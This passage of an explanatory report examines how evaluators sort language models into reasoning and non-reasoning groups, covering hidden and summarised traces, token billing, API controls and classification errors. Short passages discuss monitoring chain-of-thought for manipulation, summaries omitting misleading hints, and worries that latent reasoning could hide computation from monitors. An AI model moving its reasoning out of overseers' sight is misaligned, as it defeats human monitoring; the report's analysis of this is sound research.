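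Most recent Claude models show none of their reasoning by default. The response contains a reasoning block with an empty text field and an encrypted copy of the full trace. The developer's program cannot read this copy but sends it back with the next message so that the model can continue from its earlier reasoning. An empty block from Claude therefore means that the model wrote a trace and Anthropic withheld it. If Claude skips reasoning, the response contains no reasoning block. In Qwen3, an empty block means that the model wrote no trace.

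OpenAI and Google have similar arrangements. OpenAI's API never returns the raw trace, but developers can request a summary. In one of OpenAI's examples, a model at low effort answers a question about the capital of France, and its reasoning summary is a paragraph about keeping the answer short. The current version of Google's *Gemini thinking* also describes summaries that developers must request. Google returns an encrypted signature even when the model has barely reasoned, so the signature alone is weak evidence of a long trace.

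Developers give several reasons for hiding traces. When OpenAI launched o1, it said it wanted to monitor the model's reasoning for signs of manipulation. It argued that monitoring would work only if the model was free to express its thoughts, so OpenAI could not train the trace to follow its content policies. It also did not want to show users an unfiltered trace, and it cited user experience and competitive advantage as further reasons.

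The competitive reason concerns distillation, because a competitor could fine-tune its own models on any traces it collected. OpenAI says it guards against distillation partly by removing stored reasoning from a conversation when a developer switches to another model family or a less capable model. Anthropic says that summaries keep the benefits of reasoning while preventing misuse. Several of its models may also refuse to write out their internal reasoning in their answers.

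Another reason to omit the trace is speed. If a program does not show reasoning to its users, the API can skip the trace and start sending the answer sooner. The model still has to finish reasoning first, so this saves only transmission time.

OpenAI's monitoring argument supports leaving traces free of training pressure, and the Gemini training run described earlier shows why that matters. But when traces are hidden, only the developer can monitor them. An outside evaluator who reads a summary depends on another model to include the important parts. The summary may omit a misleading hint that the original trace mentioned, so results on the faithfulness of raw traces do not apply directly to summaries.

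### Counting and paying for reasoning tokens

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all charge for every token of the reasoning trace, even when the customer sees only a summary or nothing. A thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *How are reasoning tokens, cached tokens, input tokens, and output tokens counted*, gives the example of a response with 3,000 reasoning tokens and a 300-token answer, which OpenAI bills as about 3,300 output tokens. At Claude Fable 5.2's price of $40 per million output tokens, a response of that size would cost 13.2 cents, including 1.2 cents for the visible answer.

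Customers have to get the number of reasoning tokens from the usage data that the API returns with each response. They cannot check this number by counting the text in the response, because a summary of the reasoning is usually much shorter than the full trace.

Companies report reasoning tokens differently. OpenAI includes them in its output total and also itemizes them within it. Google leaves them out of its output total and reports them separately. One sample response in Google's documentation used 62 input tokens, 297 reasoning tokens and 171 output tokens, 530 in all. Under OpenAI's method, the same response would have 468 output tokens. An evaluator who compared the two companies' output totals without adjusting for this would greatly underestimate how much text the Gemini model had generated.

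Traces can also add to the cost of later messages. OpenAI's models before GPT-5.6 discarded earlier reasoning by default when the user sent a new message, while GPT-5.6 keeps it. The Chinese company Moonshot always keeps it for its Kimi K3.1 Pro model, and warns in its documentation that old reasoning still takes up space in the context window and that customers pay for it. The number of tokens billed in a long conversation therefore depends on both how much the model writes and whether the company keeps old traces.

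### Controls in current models

These are the controls that developers could use through each model's API in early December 2026, except for DeepSeek V4 Pro, where the last column describes what someone running the published weights can see:

| Model | Can reasoning be turned off? | Controls | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | No | Five effort levels from low to max; default high | Nothing by default; a summary on request |
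| GPT-6.2 Astra | No; "none" returns an error | Effort levels | Nothing by default; a summary on request |
| Gemini 4 | No off setting; "minimal" returns an error | Low, medium and high, plus xhigh on some models, such as Neon; default medium or high | Nothing by default; a summary on request |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | No | Low, high and max; default max | The reasoning text |
| Kimi K2.6 | Yes | On/off switch | The reasoning text when reasoning is on |
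| DeepSeek V4 Pro (open hybrid) | Yes | Non-reasoning, High and Max modes | The full trace |

Kimi K2.6 is an older model that Moonshot still offers. When a developer turns its reasoning off, the response has no field for reasoning text, according to Kimi's overview of its models.

The models in the first four rows have no official setting that lets an evaluator turn reasoning fully off. The lowest effort level is the closest substitute, but the model may still reason on some or all of the questions. Kimi K3.1 Pro also fixes the temperature at 1.0, and Google and Anthropic tell developers to leave temperature out of requests to Gemini 4 and Fable 5.2. Evaluators have less control over both sampling and reasoning on these models than they had with PaLM or GPT-3 in 2022.

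## How evaluators decide which models count as reasoning models

Before developers trained models to reason by default, evaluators treated chain of thought as a test setting, like the temperature or the number of examples in the prompt. After OpenAI released o1, evaluators began to treat reasoning as a property of the model, so they had to decide which models had it.

### Chain of thought as a choice of prompt

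In December 2023, Google announced that Gemini Ultra, the largest of its first Gemini models, had scored 90.04% on MMLU, the set of exam questions from 57 subjects. Its technical report, *Gemini* (2023), gives the previous best as 86.4%, scored by OpenAI's GPT-4. MMLU's creators had estimated that human experts would score 89.8%, and Pichai and Hassabis (2023), in *Introducing Gemini*, called Ultra the first model to outperform human experts on the test.

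The two models had taken the test in different ways. GPT-4 saw five exemplars before each question. Ultra wrote 32 chains of thought per question, and if enough of them agreed on an answer, that answer counted. If they did not, Ultra fell back on the answer it gave by greedy decoding without a chain of thought. Google used a separate set of questions to choose how much agreement to require. It also ran GPT-4 through the same procedure, so its report contains like-for-like scores:

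| Method | Gemini Ultra (%) | GPT-4 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Five exemplars | 83.7 | 86.4 |
| Greedy decoding, no chain of thought | 84.0 | 84.2 |
| 32 chains of thought, with the fallback | 90.0 | 87.3 |

Google's headline comparison used Gemini Ultra's best method but a weaker one for GPT-4. When both models used the same method, GPT-4 led by 2.7 points with five examples, and Ultra led by about the same margin with 32 chains of thought.

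Most of Ultra's gain depended on the fallback, which was to use the answer it had given without any chain whenever the chains disagreed. Using 32 chains without the fallback raised the score only from 84.0% to 85.0%, well below the level of human experts. Pichai and Hassabis wrote that the method let Gemini "think more carefully before answering difficult questions", although those were presumably the questions on which the chains disagreed most often and Ultra used the fallback.

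*Google's Multimodal Challenger*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, called the achievement misleading because GPT-4 was more accurate with five exemplars. The article wrongly described the 32 chains as 32 exemplars. Readers could make this criticism because Google listed the method beside nearly every score. Google's MMLU results also included the smaller Gemini Pro with 8 chains, Anthropic's Claude 2 with five exemplars that showed reasoning steps, and GPT-3.5 with five ordinary exemplars.

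Six months later, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *MMLU-Pro*, measured how much the choice of prompt mattered. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU, with 12,032 questions, most of which have ten options instead of four. To build it, the researchers removed 5,886 MMLU questions that more than half of a group of eight small models answered correctly, and added problems from other sources, many of which require calculation. Their standard prompt had five exemplars with reasoning steps. They also asked five models for direct answers on both benchmarks:

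| Model | MMLU, direct (%) | MMLU, with steps (%) | MMLU-Pro, direct (%) | MMLU-Pro, with steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.2 | 88.7 | 53.5 | 72.6 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.7 | 86.5 | 48.4 | 63.7 |
| Phi-3-medium | 78.0 | 79.4 | 47.5 | 55.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 66.6 | 62.7 | 31.5 | 35.4 |
| Gemma-7B | 66.0 | 62.4 | 27.0 | 33.7 |

On MMLU, writing out steps made little difference to the scores of the three stronger models and lowered the scores of the other two by almost four points each. On MMLU-Pro, it raised all five models' scores and changed the gaps between them. GPT-4 Turbo led Phi-3-medium, a Microsoft model with only 14 billion parameters, by less than one point with direct answers and by eight points with written steps.

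When Wang, Ma and colleagues tried 24 different prompts, a model's MMLU-Pro score usually varied by only about 2 points, whereas writing out steps raised GPT-4o's score by 19.1 points. Every model in the comparison has a score with and without written steps, so evaluators didn't have to decide whether GPT-4o was a reasoning model.

### Four criteria in current use

Evaluators now use at least four criteria to place a model in the reasoning group, and the same model can pass some and fail others. The last column of this table applies each criterion to DeepSeek V4 Pro with its reasoning turned off:

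| Criterion | What the evaluator checks | DeepSeek V4 Pro, reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| Visible trace | Whether the response includes a separate reasoning trace, or a summary of one | Non-reasoning |
| Reasoning training | Whether the developer trained the model to reach right answers through long traces | Reasoning |
| Reasoning setting | Whether a reasoning mode, token budget or effort level was on during the test | Non-reasoning |
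| Release date | Whether the model came out after a chosen date, here in early 2025 | Reasoning |

An evaluator can check for a visible trace in the model's output without any information from the developer, but the result depends on what the company chooses to return. *Look Light, Think Heavy* (2026), a study of models that accept images as well as text, uses a related criterion, describing reasoning models as able to write much longer chains of thought and to reflect on and correct them. This is a difference of degree, because the study also has its non-reasoning models write chains of thought in some tests. It does not set a minimum length for a reasoning model's chain.

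Classifying models by whether they were trained to reason gives the same result whatever settings a user chooses, because the training is reflected in the weights. This criterion also comes closest to what set o1 apart from GPT-4o. Outsiders can rarely confirm that a model meets it, because most companies publish little about how they train their models. Even with full disclosure, evaluators could disagree about borderline cases such as DeepSeek's small distilled models, which qualify if any training on long reasoning traces is enough but not if reinforcement learning is required.

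The reasoning setting is easy to record because the evaluator chooses it. It applies to a test run rather than a model, so a hybrid model belongs to both groups. The evaluator still has to decide how to classify in-between settings, such as the "minimal" level on Gemini 3 Flash, which usually but not always prevents reasoning. Models whose reasoning cannot be turned off belong to the reasoning group at every setting, even if they produce no trace on an easy question.

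Release date is the easiest criterion to apply because evaluators don't need to know how a model works. But it is reliable only if the whole industry switched to reasoning models at about the same time. Evaluators would misclassify any model without reasoning that a company released after the chosen date.

### How the label changes the test

Artificial Analysis classifies hybrid models by the setting in which it tests them. Its page *Kimi*, which compares Moonshot's models, has separate entries for "Kimi K2.6" and "Kimi K2.6 (non-reasoning)", both at the same price. The page's total of seven Kimi models is a count of configurations, so averaging scores across the list would count K2.6 twice.

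Artificial Analysis classifies a model with only one mode by how it answers. Its *Kimi K2* classes the older model of that name as non-reasoning because it responds directly, "without extended chain-of-thought reasoning". The word "extended" allows for a short chain of thought within the answer.

The label also determines a model's comparison group. Artificial Analysis compares non-reasoning models only with one another, but compares reasoning models with both groups. Kimi K2, for example, is labelled non-reasoning and takes 1.07 seconds to begin its answer, which the company calls very competitive against a median of 2.56 seconds for open-weight non-reasoning models of similar size.

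The same applies to ratings of intelligence. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K2.6 (Non-reasoning)の知能、性能、料金の分析*, a Japanese-language profile from before the index's latest revision, gives K2.6 without reasoning the highest of four ratings. If the rating follows the same rule, K2.6 does well only in comparison with other non-reasoning models. The rating was based on a score of 24, which was an estimate because the company had not yet run its own test.

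Artificial Analysis' stated principles include testing all models under "identical conditions". It applies the same rules to every model, but two of them depend on whether the model is labeled a reasoning model. Non-reasoning models run at a temperature of 0 with at most 16,384 output tokens, while reasoning models run at 0.6 with as many tokens as the developer allows.

The difference in temperature can raise or lower a score. Suppose a model chooses between two answers in a single token. If it gives the right answer a probability of 60% at temperature 1, it picks that answer about 66% of the time at 0.6 and always at 0. If the probability is 40% at temperature 1, it picks the right answer about 34% of the time at 0.6 and never at 0. These effects may largely cancel out over a whole benchmark, though this isn't guaranteed.

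The two groups' temperature settings also affect what repeated attempts measure. Artificial Analysis gives each model five attempts at some tests and averages the results. At a temperature of 0.6, the attempts are separate samples, but at 0, greedy decoding should in principle produce the same text every time, so the average provides little evidence of how the model would do with another sample.

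The token limit is more likely to favour reasoning models. A model that needs 20,000 tokens to solve a problem would fail under the non-reasoning limit but could succeed under the reasoning limit. Few direct answers are that long, so the limit matters most for models that are labelled non-reasoning but still write out long solutions. Under the tight limits in Yang's comparison, most of the change in score came from whether models finished within the limit.

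Treating the groups differently makes sense because a limit of 16,384 tokens for every model would cut off many reasoning traces, and the resulting scores would not reflect how customers use the models. Other evaluators make a similar distinction. In *From KMMLU-REDUX to PRO*, Hong, Kim and colleagues (2025) built two benchmarks from Korean qualification exams. They used greedy decoding for non-reasoning models and a temperature of 0.6 for reasoning models. By default, they told models in both groups to think step by step, so their non-reasoning group consists largely of models that wrote a chain of thought because they were prompted to, as PaLM did in 2022.

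A gap between two labelled groups, or between DeepSeek V4 Pro's scores of 23 and 13, can therefore reflect temperature and token limits as well as reasoning.

Some measurements apply to every model, whether or not it is labeled a reasoning model. Artificial Analysis' *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology* defines the "time to first answer token" as the wait from sending a request to receiving the first token of the answer, including any time spent reasoning. The company also counts reasoning tokens as each provider reports them, whether or not the provider returns their text. An evaluator could record these counts for each model instead of sorting models into two groups.

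### Epoch AI's cutoff date

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, sorts models mainly by date. Its September 2026 analysis compares how fast the best reasoning and non-reasoning models have improved on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 on the ECI and GPT-5 scores 150.

Epoch AI uses the release of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025 as its cutoff. It counts every later model as reasoning and every model up to and including GPT-4.5 as non-reasoning, with seven exceptions: o1-preview, o1-mini, o1, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It gives simplicity as its only reason for the rule.

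This rule puts several models in the reasoning group that their developers did not present as reasoning models:

- **DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025).** DeepSeek updated V3 on 24 March, while it still offered R1 as its separate reasoning model. The original V3, from December 2024, is in the non-reasoning group.
- **GPT-4.1.** OpenAI released it on 14 April, two days before its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini.
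- **Qwen3-235B-Instruct.** Alibaba released it on 25 July alongside a separate "thinking" version, but both are in the reasoning group.

Kimi K2, which Artificial Analysis classes as non-reasoning, is also in the group because Moonshot released it in July 2025.

These cases do not change Epoch AI's trend for reasoning models. Each trend line uses only the models that had the highest score in their group when they were released, 13 for reasoning and 10 for non-reasoning. The four models scored between 137.1 and 140.6, below the 142.7 that o1 had already reached in December 2024.

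Epoch AI's trend line for non-reasoning models ends with GPT-4.5 at 137.6. If Epoch AI had classed Kimi K2 as non-reasoning, the model's score of 140.6 would have set a new high for the group and extended the line by more than four months. It would probably also have made the line steeper, because the score is above the level that the existing line would reach by July 2025.

The seven exceptions matter for the same reason. Only o1-mini and o1 set a record among reasoning models, so the other five don't affect the line for that group. But if the exceptions had covered only o1-preview, o1-mini and o1, DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have counted as non-reasoning models, and each would have set a record among those.

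A cutoff date also makes it harder to tell whether a difference between the groups comes from reasoning or from something else that changed over time, such as better training data or more computing power. New models entered both groups only between 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, and 27 February 2025. Every earlier model is classed as non-reasoning and every later one as reasoning, so outside those five and a half months the release date alone determines the label.

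The rule also gives each hybrid model a single label. Epoch AI's data have one entry for DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813, with a score of 155.2 in the reasoning group, while Artificial Analysis has three entries with two different labels. One entry is probably enough for a study of the best available models, since only the strongest setting matters there, but it cannot show how much of the score depends on reasoning.

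### Leaving out pairs of unknown origin

Hong and colleagues used a loose rule for their main results, where they labeled each model as reasoning or non-reasoning and included OpenAI's o1, o3 and GPT-4.1. To measure what reasoning adds, they used a stricter rule and compared each reasoning model only with its own non-reasoning counterpart. They left out pairs such as GPT-4.1 and the o-series because OpenAI had not disclosed whether those models shared an architecture, so a difference in their scores might have had nothing to do with reasoning.

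This left 11 pairs. Nine were hybrid models run with reasoning on and off: six sizes of Qwen3, two sizes of LG's EXAONE 4.0, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is closed, but it qualified because Anthropic offers both modes in one model. The other two pairs were separate models with a known relationship. One was DeepSeek's V3 and R1, and the other was Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and a Llama model of the same size that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's traces.

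A shared architecture is still a fairly weak requirement. V3 and R1 share a design and a pretrained base, but DeepSeek gave them different post-training, which covered writing and other general tasks as well as reasoning. Their scores may therefore differ for reasons besides the trace. The nine hybrids avoid this problem because each uses the same weights in both modes, although the sampling temperature changed with the mode.

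The stricter rule also excludes many of the strongest models. o1 had the highest average score in the main results but is not in any of the pairs. The rule would exclude more models today, because Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 have no setting that turns reasoning off.

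## Models that are misplaced when grouped by visible reasoning

Some models' reasoning cannot be turned off, so evaluators who want to include them need another way to group models. The easiest is to check whether the response contains a reasoning trace or a summary of one. Anyone can repeat this check with a single request, without knowing how the developer trained the model.

In late 2024, the check was also nearly exact. The few models that wrote a separate trace, such as o1, were the ones that developers had trained to reason. They generated far more text than other models, which made them more expensive to test. According to *Benchmarking Costs Climb*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, Artificial Analysis spent around $5,200 on testing 12 reasoning models and around $2,400 on more than 80 non-reasoning ones. That is about $430 per reasoning model and less than $30 per non-reasoning model,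 although higher prices per token probably explain part of the difference. The difference was small between some models, such as o1-mini, which cost $141 to test, and GPT-4o, which cost $109.

A visible trace, reasoning training and a high token count no longer occur together as reliably as they once did. Whether several kinds of model count as reasoning models now depends on which of these three features the evaluator checks.

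### Hidden traces

By default, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra return none of their reasoning text, so an evaluator who looked only at their default responses would put two of the strongest available models in the non-reasoning group. Changing one field in the request to ask for a summary would move both to the reasoning group. Both count as reasoning models under a criterion based on training, and also under one based on tokens, because the companies charge for hidden reasoning.

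*Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models*, by Nous Research, a company that develops open-weight models, shows how an outsider can use billing to detect hidden reasoning. In mid-2025, the company compared the number of characters it received, including any displayed reasoning, with the number of tokens it paid for. Open-weight models returned 3 to 3.4 characters per token, which is normal for text. Gemini models returned about 1, and OpenAI's models and most Claude models returned about 0.3, so customers did not receive most of the text they paid for.

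Where no trace was available, Nous Research estimated its length as

reasoning tokens ≈ billed output tokens − (characters in the answer / 3.1).

If a 620-character answer is billed at 2,200 output tokens, the answer accounts for about 200 of them and the trace for about 2,000. Nous Research needed this estimate because the reasoning token counts companies reported were often unreliable. For Claude models, the count covered only the summary. For some other models, it exceeded the total number of tokens generated.

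### Reasoning switched off, or hardly used

DeepSeek V4 Pro was trained as a reasoning model, but it shows no visible trace when its reasoning is turned off, so grouping by visible reasoning classes it as a non-reasoning model. It usually uses few tokens in this setting, though it can use more if it writes out steps in the answer. The right label depends on the purpose. A customer choosing between settings needs to know how the model performs with reasoning off, while a researcher studying the effects of reasoning training would be misled if V4 Pro were classed as a model without that training.

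A model can still do a fair amount of work without writing a trace. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and Woodruff tested 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, on 43 benchmarks while preventing them from writing any reasoning before the answer. GPT-5.5 had a time horizon of about three minutes, meaning it succeeded half the time on questions that take a person that long. They also measured difficulty by the smallest number of reasoning tokens that OpenAI's o3-mini needed to solve each question. On that scale, GPT-5.5's horizon was about 1,500 tokens.

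The time horizon without a chain of thought has doubled roughly every 373 days since 2019, with a 95% confidence interval of 167 to 691 days. Claude Opus 4.7 estimated some of the human task times used in this calculation, but the measure based on o3-mini's tokens gives a similar doubling time of 437 days. A 2026 model that produces no reasoning tokens therefore does much more computation than a 2019 model that also produces none.

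Some models reason at length only when a question needs it. Nous Research asked OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B which continent Brazil is on, and its reasoning trace contained only the question and the answer. For the same question, an updated version of DeepSeek-R1 wrote a paragraph checking the fact and raising the possibility that the user had a school assignment. On a competition problem about apple trees, GPT-OSS-120B used an average of 268 reasoning tokens, while R1 used 3,104.

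GPT-OSS-120B also reasoned much less about a puzzle it apparently knew. In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, only one of which hides a car, and the host then opens another door with no car behind it. In its trace, the model simply gave the well-known solution, to switch doors. When Nous Research changed the puzzle so that two doors hid cars and the host revealed one of the cars, the model worked through the probabilities and correctly advised the contestant not to switch.

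The visible-trace criterion puts GPT-OSS-120B in the reasoning group even when its trace only repeats the question. A Claude model with adaptive thinking may write no trace on an easy question, so its label could change from one question to the next. An evaluator could label the whole test run instead, but would then have to decide how many answers need a trace. A token criterion could put such a model in the non-reasoning group on an easy benchmark and in the reasoning group on a hard one. Only a training criterion gives it the same label on every question and benchmark.

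### Working written in the answer

Artificial Analysis classes Kimi K2 as non-reasoning, but the model scored 57.0% on the 2025 AIME and 76.6% on GPQA Diamond, less than a point below o1's score on that test. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K2 0905* also labels the model's September 2025 update non-reasoning.

Kimi K2 almost certainly wrote out its working on the AIME. Contestants have three hours for 15 problems, an average of 12 minutes each. Even GPT-5.5, a much newer model, has a time horizon of only about three minutes when it has to answer without writing out its working. Some of the problems may have been in Kimi K2's training data, since the competition took place months before the model's release, but memorization alone is unlikely to explain its score.

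Kimi K2 and the March 2025 update of DeepSeek-V3 are non-reasoning models under the visible-trace criterion because their steps are part of the answer and not in a separate block. A token criterion might well put either model in the reasoning group on hard mathematics. To apply a training criterion, an evaluator needs details of each model's post-training and has to decide how long a solution must be to count as a long trace.

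It is hard to set a threshold for a criterion based on token counts. *Spicing up Genetic Netlist Generation with LLMs* (2026), a study of a task involving netlists (text descriptions of electronic circuits), reports response lengths for four models. Google's Gemma 3 27B, which wrote no separate reasoning trace, averaged about 1,200 characters. Qwen3.5 27B averaged about 21,800 characters of trace and 1,300 of answer, roughly 19 times Gemma's total. The smaller Qwen3.5 9B averaged about 6,400 characters in total, closer to Gemma than to the larger Qwen model. The lengths of individual responses also overlapped, as Gemma's longest response had almost 17,000 characters and the larger Qwen model's shortest trace had about 1,200.

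An older chat model given a chain-of-thought prompt also writes its working in the answer. GPT-4o, for example, gained 19.1 points on MMLU-Pro by writing out steps. An evaluator who requires a separate trace would classify it as a non-reasoning model with or without those steps, but if any visible steps are enough, the prompt alone puts it in the reasoning group. Grouped by training, GPT-4o is a non-reasoning model whichever way it is prompted, at least based on what OpenAI has disclosed. Grouped by token use, its classification would depend on the threshold.

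*On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (Højer, 2025) argues that "reasoning" in research on language models has come to describe the format of a model's output rather than a logical process. The visible-trace criterion is even narrower, because it depends on where the text appears. The same 500 tokens of working count as a reasoning trace if the model writes them between markers for a reasoning block, but not if it writes them at the start of its answer. The model can use its intermediate results in either case, so their position makes little difference to the extra computation.

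### Agents that reason between tool calls

An agent is a model that works through a task by calling tools and reading the results. It may open a file without reasoning, write a long reasoning trace after a test fails, and then edit the file, again without reasoning. An evaluator who checked only the first step would find no trace. Claude Sonnet 5.5 is especially hard to classify when it uses its "between_tools" option, because the evaluator has to decide whether the progress updates count as a trace.

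A training criterion avoids this problem because it labels the whole model instead of each step. Token counts are less useful for agents, because an agent's output includes tool calls and files as well as reasoning. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees with the philosopher Toby Ord that reinforcement learning makes new tasks possible largely by letting models use longer outputs productively, whether these are chains of thought, tool calls or other writing. An agent that never writes a separate reasoning trace could therefore generate as many tokens as one that reasons at length.

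An agent can also do some of its reasoning without writing text. *Hybrid Reasoning Agents* (Zou, 2026) describes agents that call tools in text but can switch to reasoning in the network's internal numbers. Across 11 benchmarks, they performed 10.4% better than the text-based and other agents they were compared with, and used 35.5% to 54.7% fewer tokens. Judged by token count, these agents would seem to have reasoned less than the ones they outperformed.

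### Computation without text

A model's hidden state is the set of numbers its layers compute for each token. An ordinary model uses its final hidden state to pick a token and passes only that token to the next step. Coconut, a method Meta researchers published in 2024, feeds the final hidden state directly back into the model as its next input during reasoning, without picking a token. Reasoning in hidden states instead of text is called latent reasoning.

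*Recycler* (2026), from researchers at ByteDance, describes a less radical design. The model still writes a token at every step, but it also passes its hidden state to the next step. The written text therefore contains only part of what the model carries forward.

Recurrent-depth models, also called looped transformers, run some of their layers several times before producing each token, which lets them do more operations in sequence without writing more tokens. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) announces an open-weight model that runs its middle layers three times for every token. To study the effect, the company also trained a research model with an adjustable number of loops. Without a chain of thought, this model had a time horizon of 16 seconds with one pass and 37 seconds with three.

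The research model's written reasoning stayed legible but became shorter as the number of loops increased. The model could therefore be reasoning more while writing fewer tokens. Looping did not improve results on tests that mainly require knowledge, which fits the idea that looping adds serial computation.

Inkling 2 Mini writes a chain of thought, so it can pass the visible-trace check, but its trace represents less of the total computation than an ordinary model's does. A model that reasoned entirely in hidden states would count as non-reasoning under both the visible-trace and token criteria. It would also fail a training criterion that requires rewards for answers reached through a long written trace, unless the evaluator extended the definition to include latent reasoning.

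GPT-6 Astra, a leading commercial model, may already use looping. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced the model's release to ChatGPT subscribers and API customers. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) quotes a TechCrunch article on reports that the model uses recurrent depth to a limited extent. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research worried that a natural next step would be to scale up the technique until models reason almost entirely in hidden states.

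The extra depth in Astra appears to be modest. 华尔街见闻's *万字详解GPT-6 Astra，Sebastian Raschka带你读懂循环Transformer与隐藏的思维链*, a Chinese translation of an article by Raschka, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the depth of computation in current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. The article argues that Astra's traces are shorter because a stronger model makes fewer mistakes and backtracks less, and that there is no evidence that looping is responsible. If so, a short trace can result from greater ability as well as from hidden computation, and the token count doesn't show which.

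These are the labels that each criterion gives:

| Case | Visible trace | Reasoning training | Tokens generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden trace (Claude Fable 5.2 by default) | Non-reasoning, unless the evaluator requests a summary | Reasoning | Reasoning, based on billed tokens |
| Hybrid with reasoning off (DeepSeek V4 Pro) | Non-reasoning | Reasoning | Usually non-reasoning |
| Model that may skip reasoning on easy questions (Claude with adaptive thinking) | Varies by question | Reasoning | Varies by question |
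| Long working in the answer (Kimi K2) | Non-reasoning | Depends on details of post-training | Possibly reasoning on hard problems |
| Older chat model with a chain-of-thought prompt (GPT-4o) | Non-reasoning, unless steps in the answer count | Non-reasoning | Depends on the threshold |
| Agent that reasons between tool calls | Varies by step | Reasoning | Probably reasoning, but the count includes other output |
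| Looped model that writes a trace (Inkling 2 Mini) | Reasoning | Reasoning, if its post-training rewarded long traces | Count understates the computation |
| Model that reasons only in hidden states | Non-reasoning | Depends on whether the definition requires text | Non-reasoning |

### Longer answers in the non-reasoning group

The non-reasoning group has changed. Epoch AI reported in a 2025 newsletter that models' responses to benchmark questions were getting longer. *Brevity is the soul of sustainability* (2025) shows how much response length varies among chat models without a separate reasoning trace. The ratio of average response length to average reference answer length was mostly between 1 and 3 for models in the GPT-3 family, mostly between 3 and 10 for GPT-4 and Llama 2 models, and often above 10 for Llama 3.1 models. Even on two datasets where the reference answers averaged fewer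 than 10 tokens, the models' responses averaged between 20 and 1,500 tokens.

A "non-reasoning" model from 2024 may therefore write a several times longer answer to the same question than one from 2022. On questions with short factual answers, much of the extra text is probably padding. On mathematics problems, it is more likely to include intermediate steps, which would give the non-reasoning group some of the benefit of a chain of thought and narrow its gap with the reasoning group.

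Newer reasoning models can need fewer tokens to reach the same result. Epoch AI reports that in April 2025, o4-mini at high effort needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 at low effort reached the same score with about 5 million. A token threshold that separated reasoning models from other models well in one year could therefore misplace many models in the next.

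Longer responses do not necessarily reflect better reasoning. *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling* (2025) compares the lengths of correct and incorrect responses to the same question. For reasoning models, shorter responses were more likely to be correct, perhaps because models keep writing when they are stuck. For non-reasoning models, length was not consistently related to accuracy.

A token criterion also needs data that evaluators often do not collect. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) observes that most benchmarks focus on accuracy, robustness and safety and give little weight to length. Checking for a visible trace is much easier than finding comparable token counts for a hundred models.

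### How misplaced models change the measured gap

Misplaced models usually make the difference between two groups look smaller than it is. Suppose that reasoning models have a true mean score of μ_R and non-reasoning models a true mean of μ_N, so the true difference is D = μ_R − μ_N. Let p be the share of models in the labelled reasoning group that belong there, and q the share of models in the labelled non-reasoning group that belong there. If misplaced models score like the rest of their true group on average, the means of the labelled groups are

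reasoning: pμ_R + (1 − p)μ_N

non-reasoning: qμ_N + (1 − q)μ_R

and the difference between them is

(p + q − 1)D.

If the true difference is 10 points, p = 0.8 and q = 0.9, the evaluator would observe a difference of 7 points. The average score of the labelled reasoning group is 2 points too low because a fifth of its models are not reasoning models, and that of the non-reasoning group is 1 point too high because a tenth of its models are. If p and q add up to 1, the observed difference is zero. An evaluator who knew p and q, for example from checking a sample of models by hand, could recover the true difference by dividing the observed 7 points by p + q − 1, which is 0.7 here.

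The values of p and q depend on how common reasoning models are as well as on how often the criterion fails. Suppose an evaluator labels 20% of reasoning models as non-reasoning but makes no other mistakes. If 10 of 100 models are reasoning models, the non-reasoning group contains 90 correctly labeled models and 2 mislabeled ones, and a true difference of 10 points appears as 9.8. If 80 of the 100 are reasoning models, the non-reasoning group contains 20 correctly labeled models and 16 mislabeled ones, and the same difference appears as 5.6. A criterion that caused little error in late 2024 could therefore cause a large error after most developers had switched to reasoning models, even if it failed no more often.

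The formula assumes that misplaced models are typical of their true group, which they may not be. Let D now be the difference between correctly placed models only. If non-reasoning models in the reasoning group score u points above correctly placed non-reasoning models, and reasoning models in the non-reasoning group score v points above correctly placed reasoning models, the observed difference is

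(p + q − 1)D + (1 − p)u − (1 − q)v.

Epoch AI's date rule can make u positive, because it places recent and fairly strong models such as Kimi K2 in the reasoning group. If u = 5 and v = 0, with p, q and D unchanged, the observed difference rises from 7 to 8 points. If u = 20, it reaches 11 points, which overstates the true difference. But the misplaced models would then have to outperform the correctly placed reasoning models by 10 points.

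Hidden traces are more likely to make v positive, because several of the strongest models return no reasoning text by default. Suppose every model in the reasoning group belongs there, but half of the non-reasoning group are reasoning models with hidden traces, and these score 10 points above the correctly placed reasoning models. If D is again 10, the formula gives 5 − 5 = 0, so the two groups would have the same average score even though every reasoning model outscored the average of the models that don't reason.

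## What comparisons between the two groups have found

Some evaluators compare the two groups by tracking how fast the best score in each has risen, while others give the same test to a sample of models from both. Reasoning models come out ahead in both kinds of comparison. The reason is less clear, because reasoning models also tend to be newer, and developers changed several other things at about the same time.

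### Eight curves and four measures of progress

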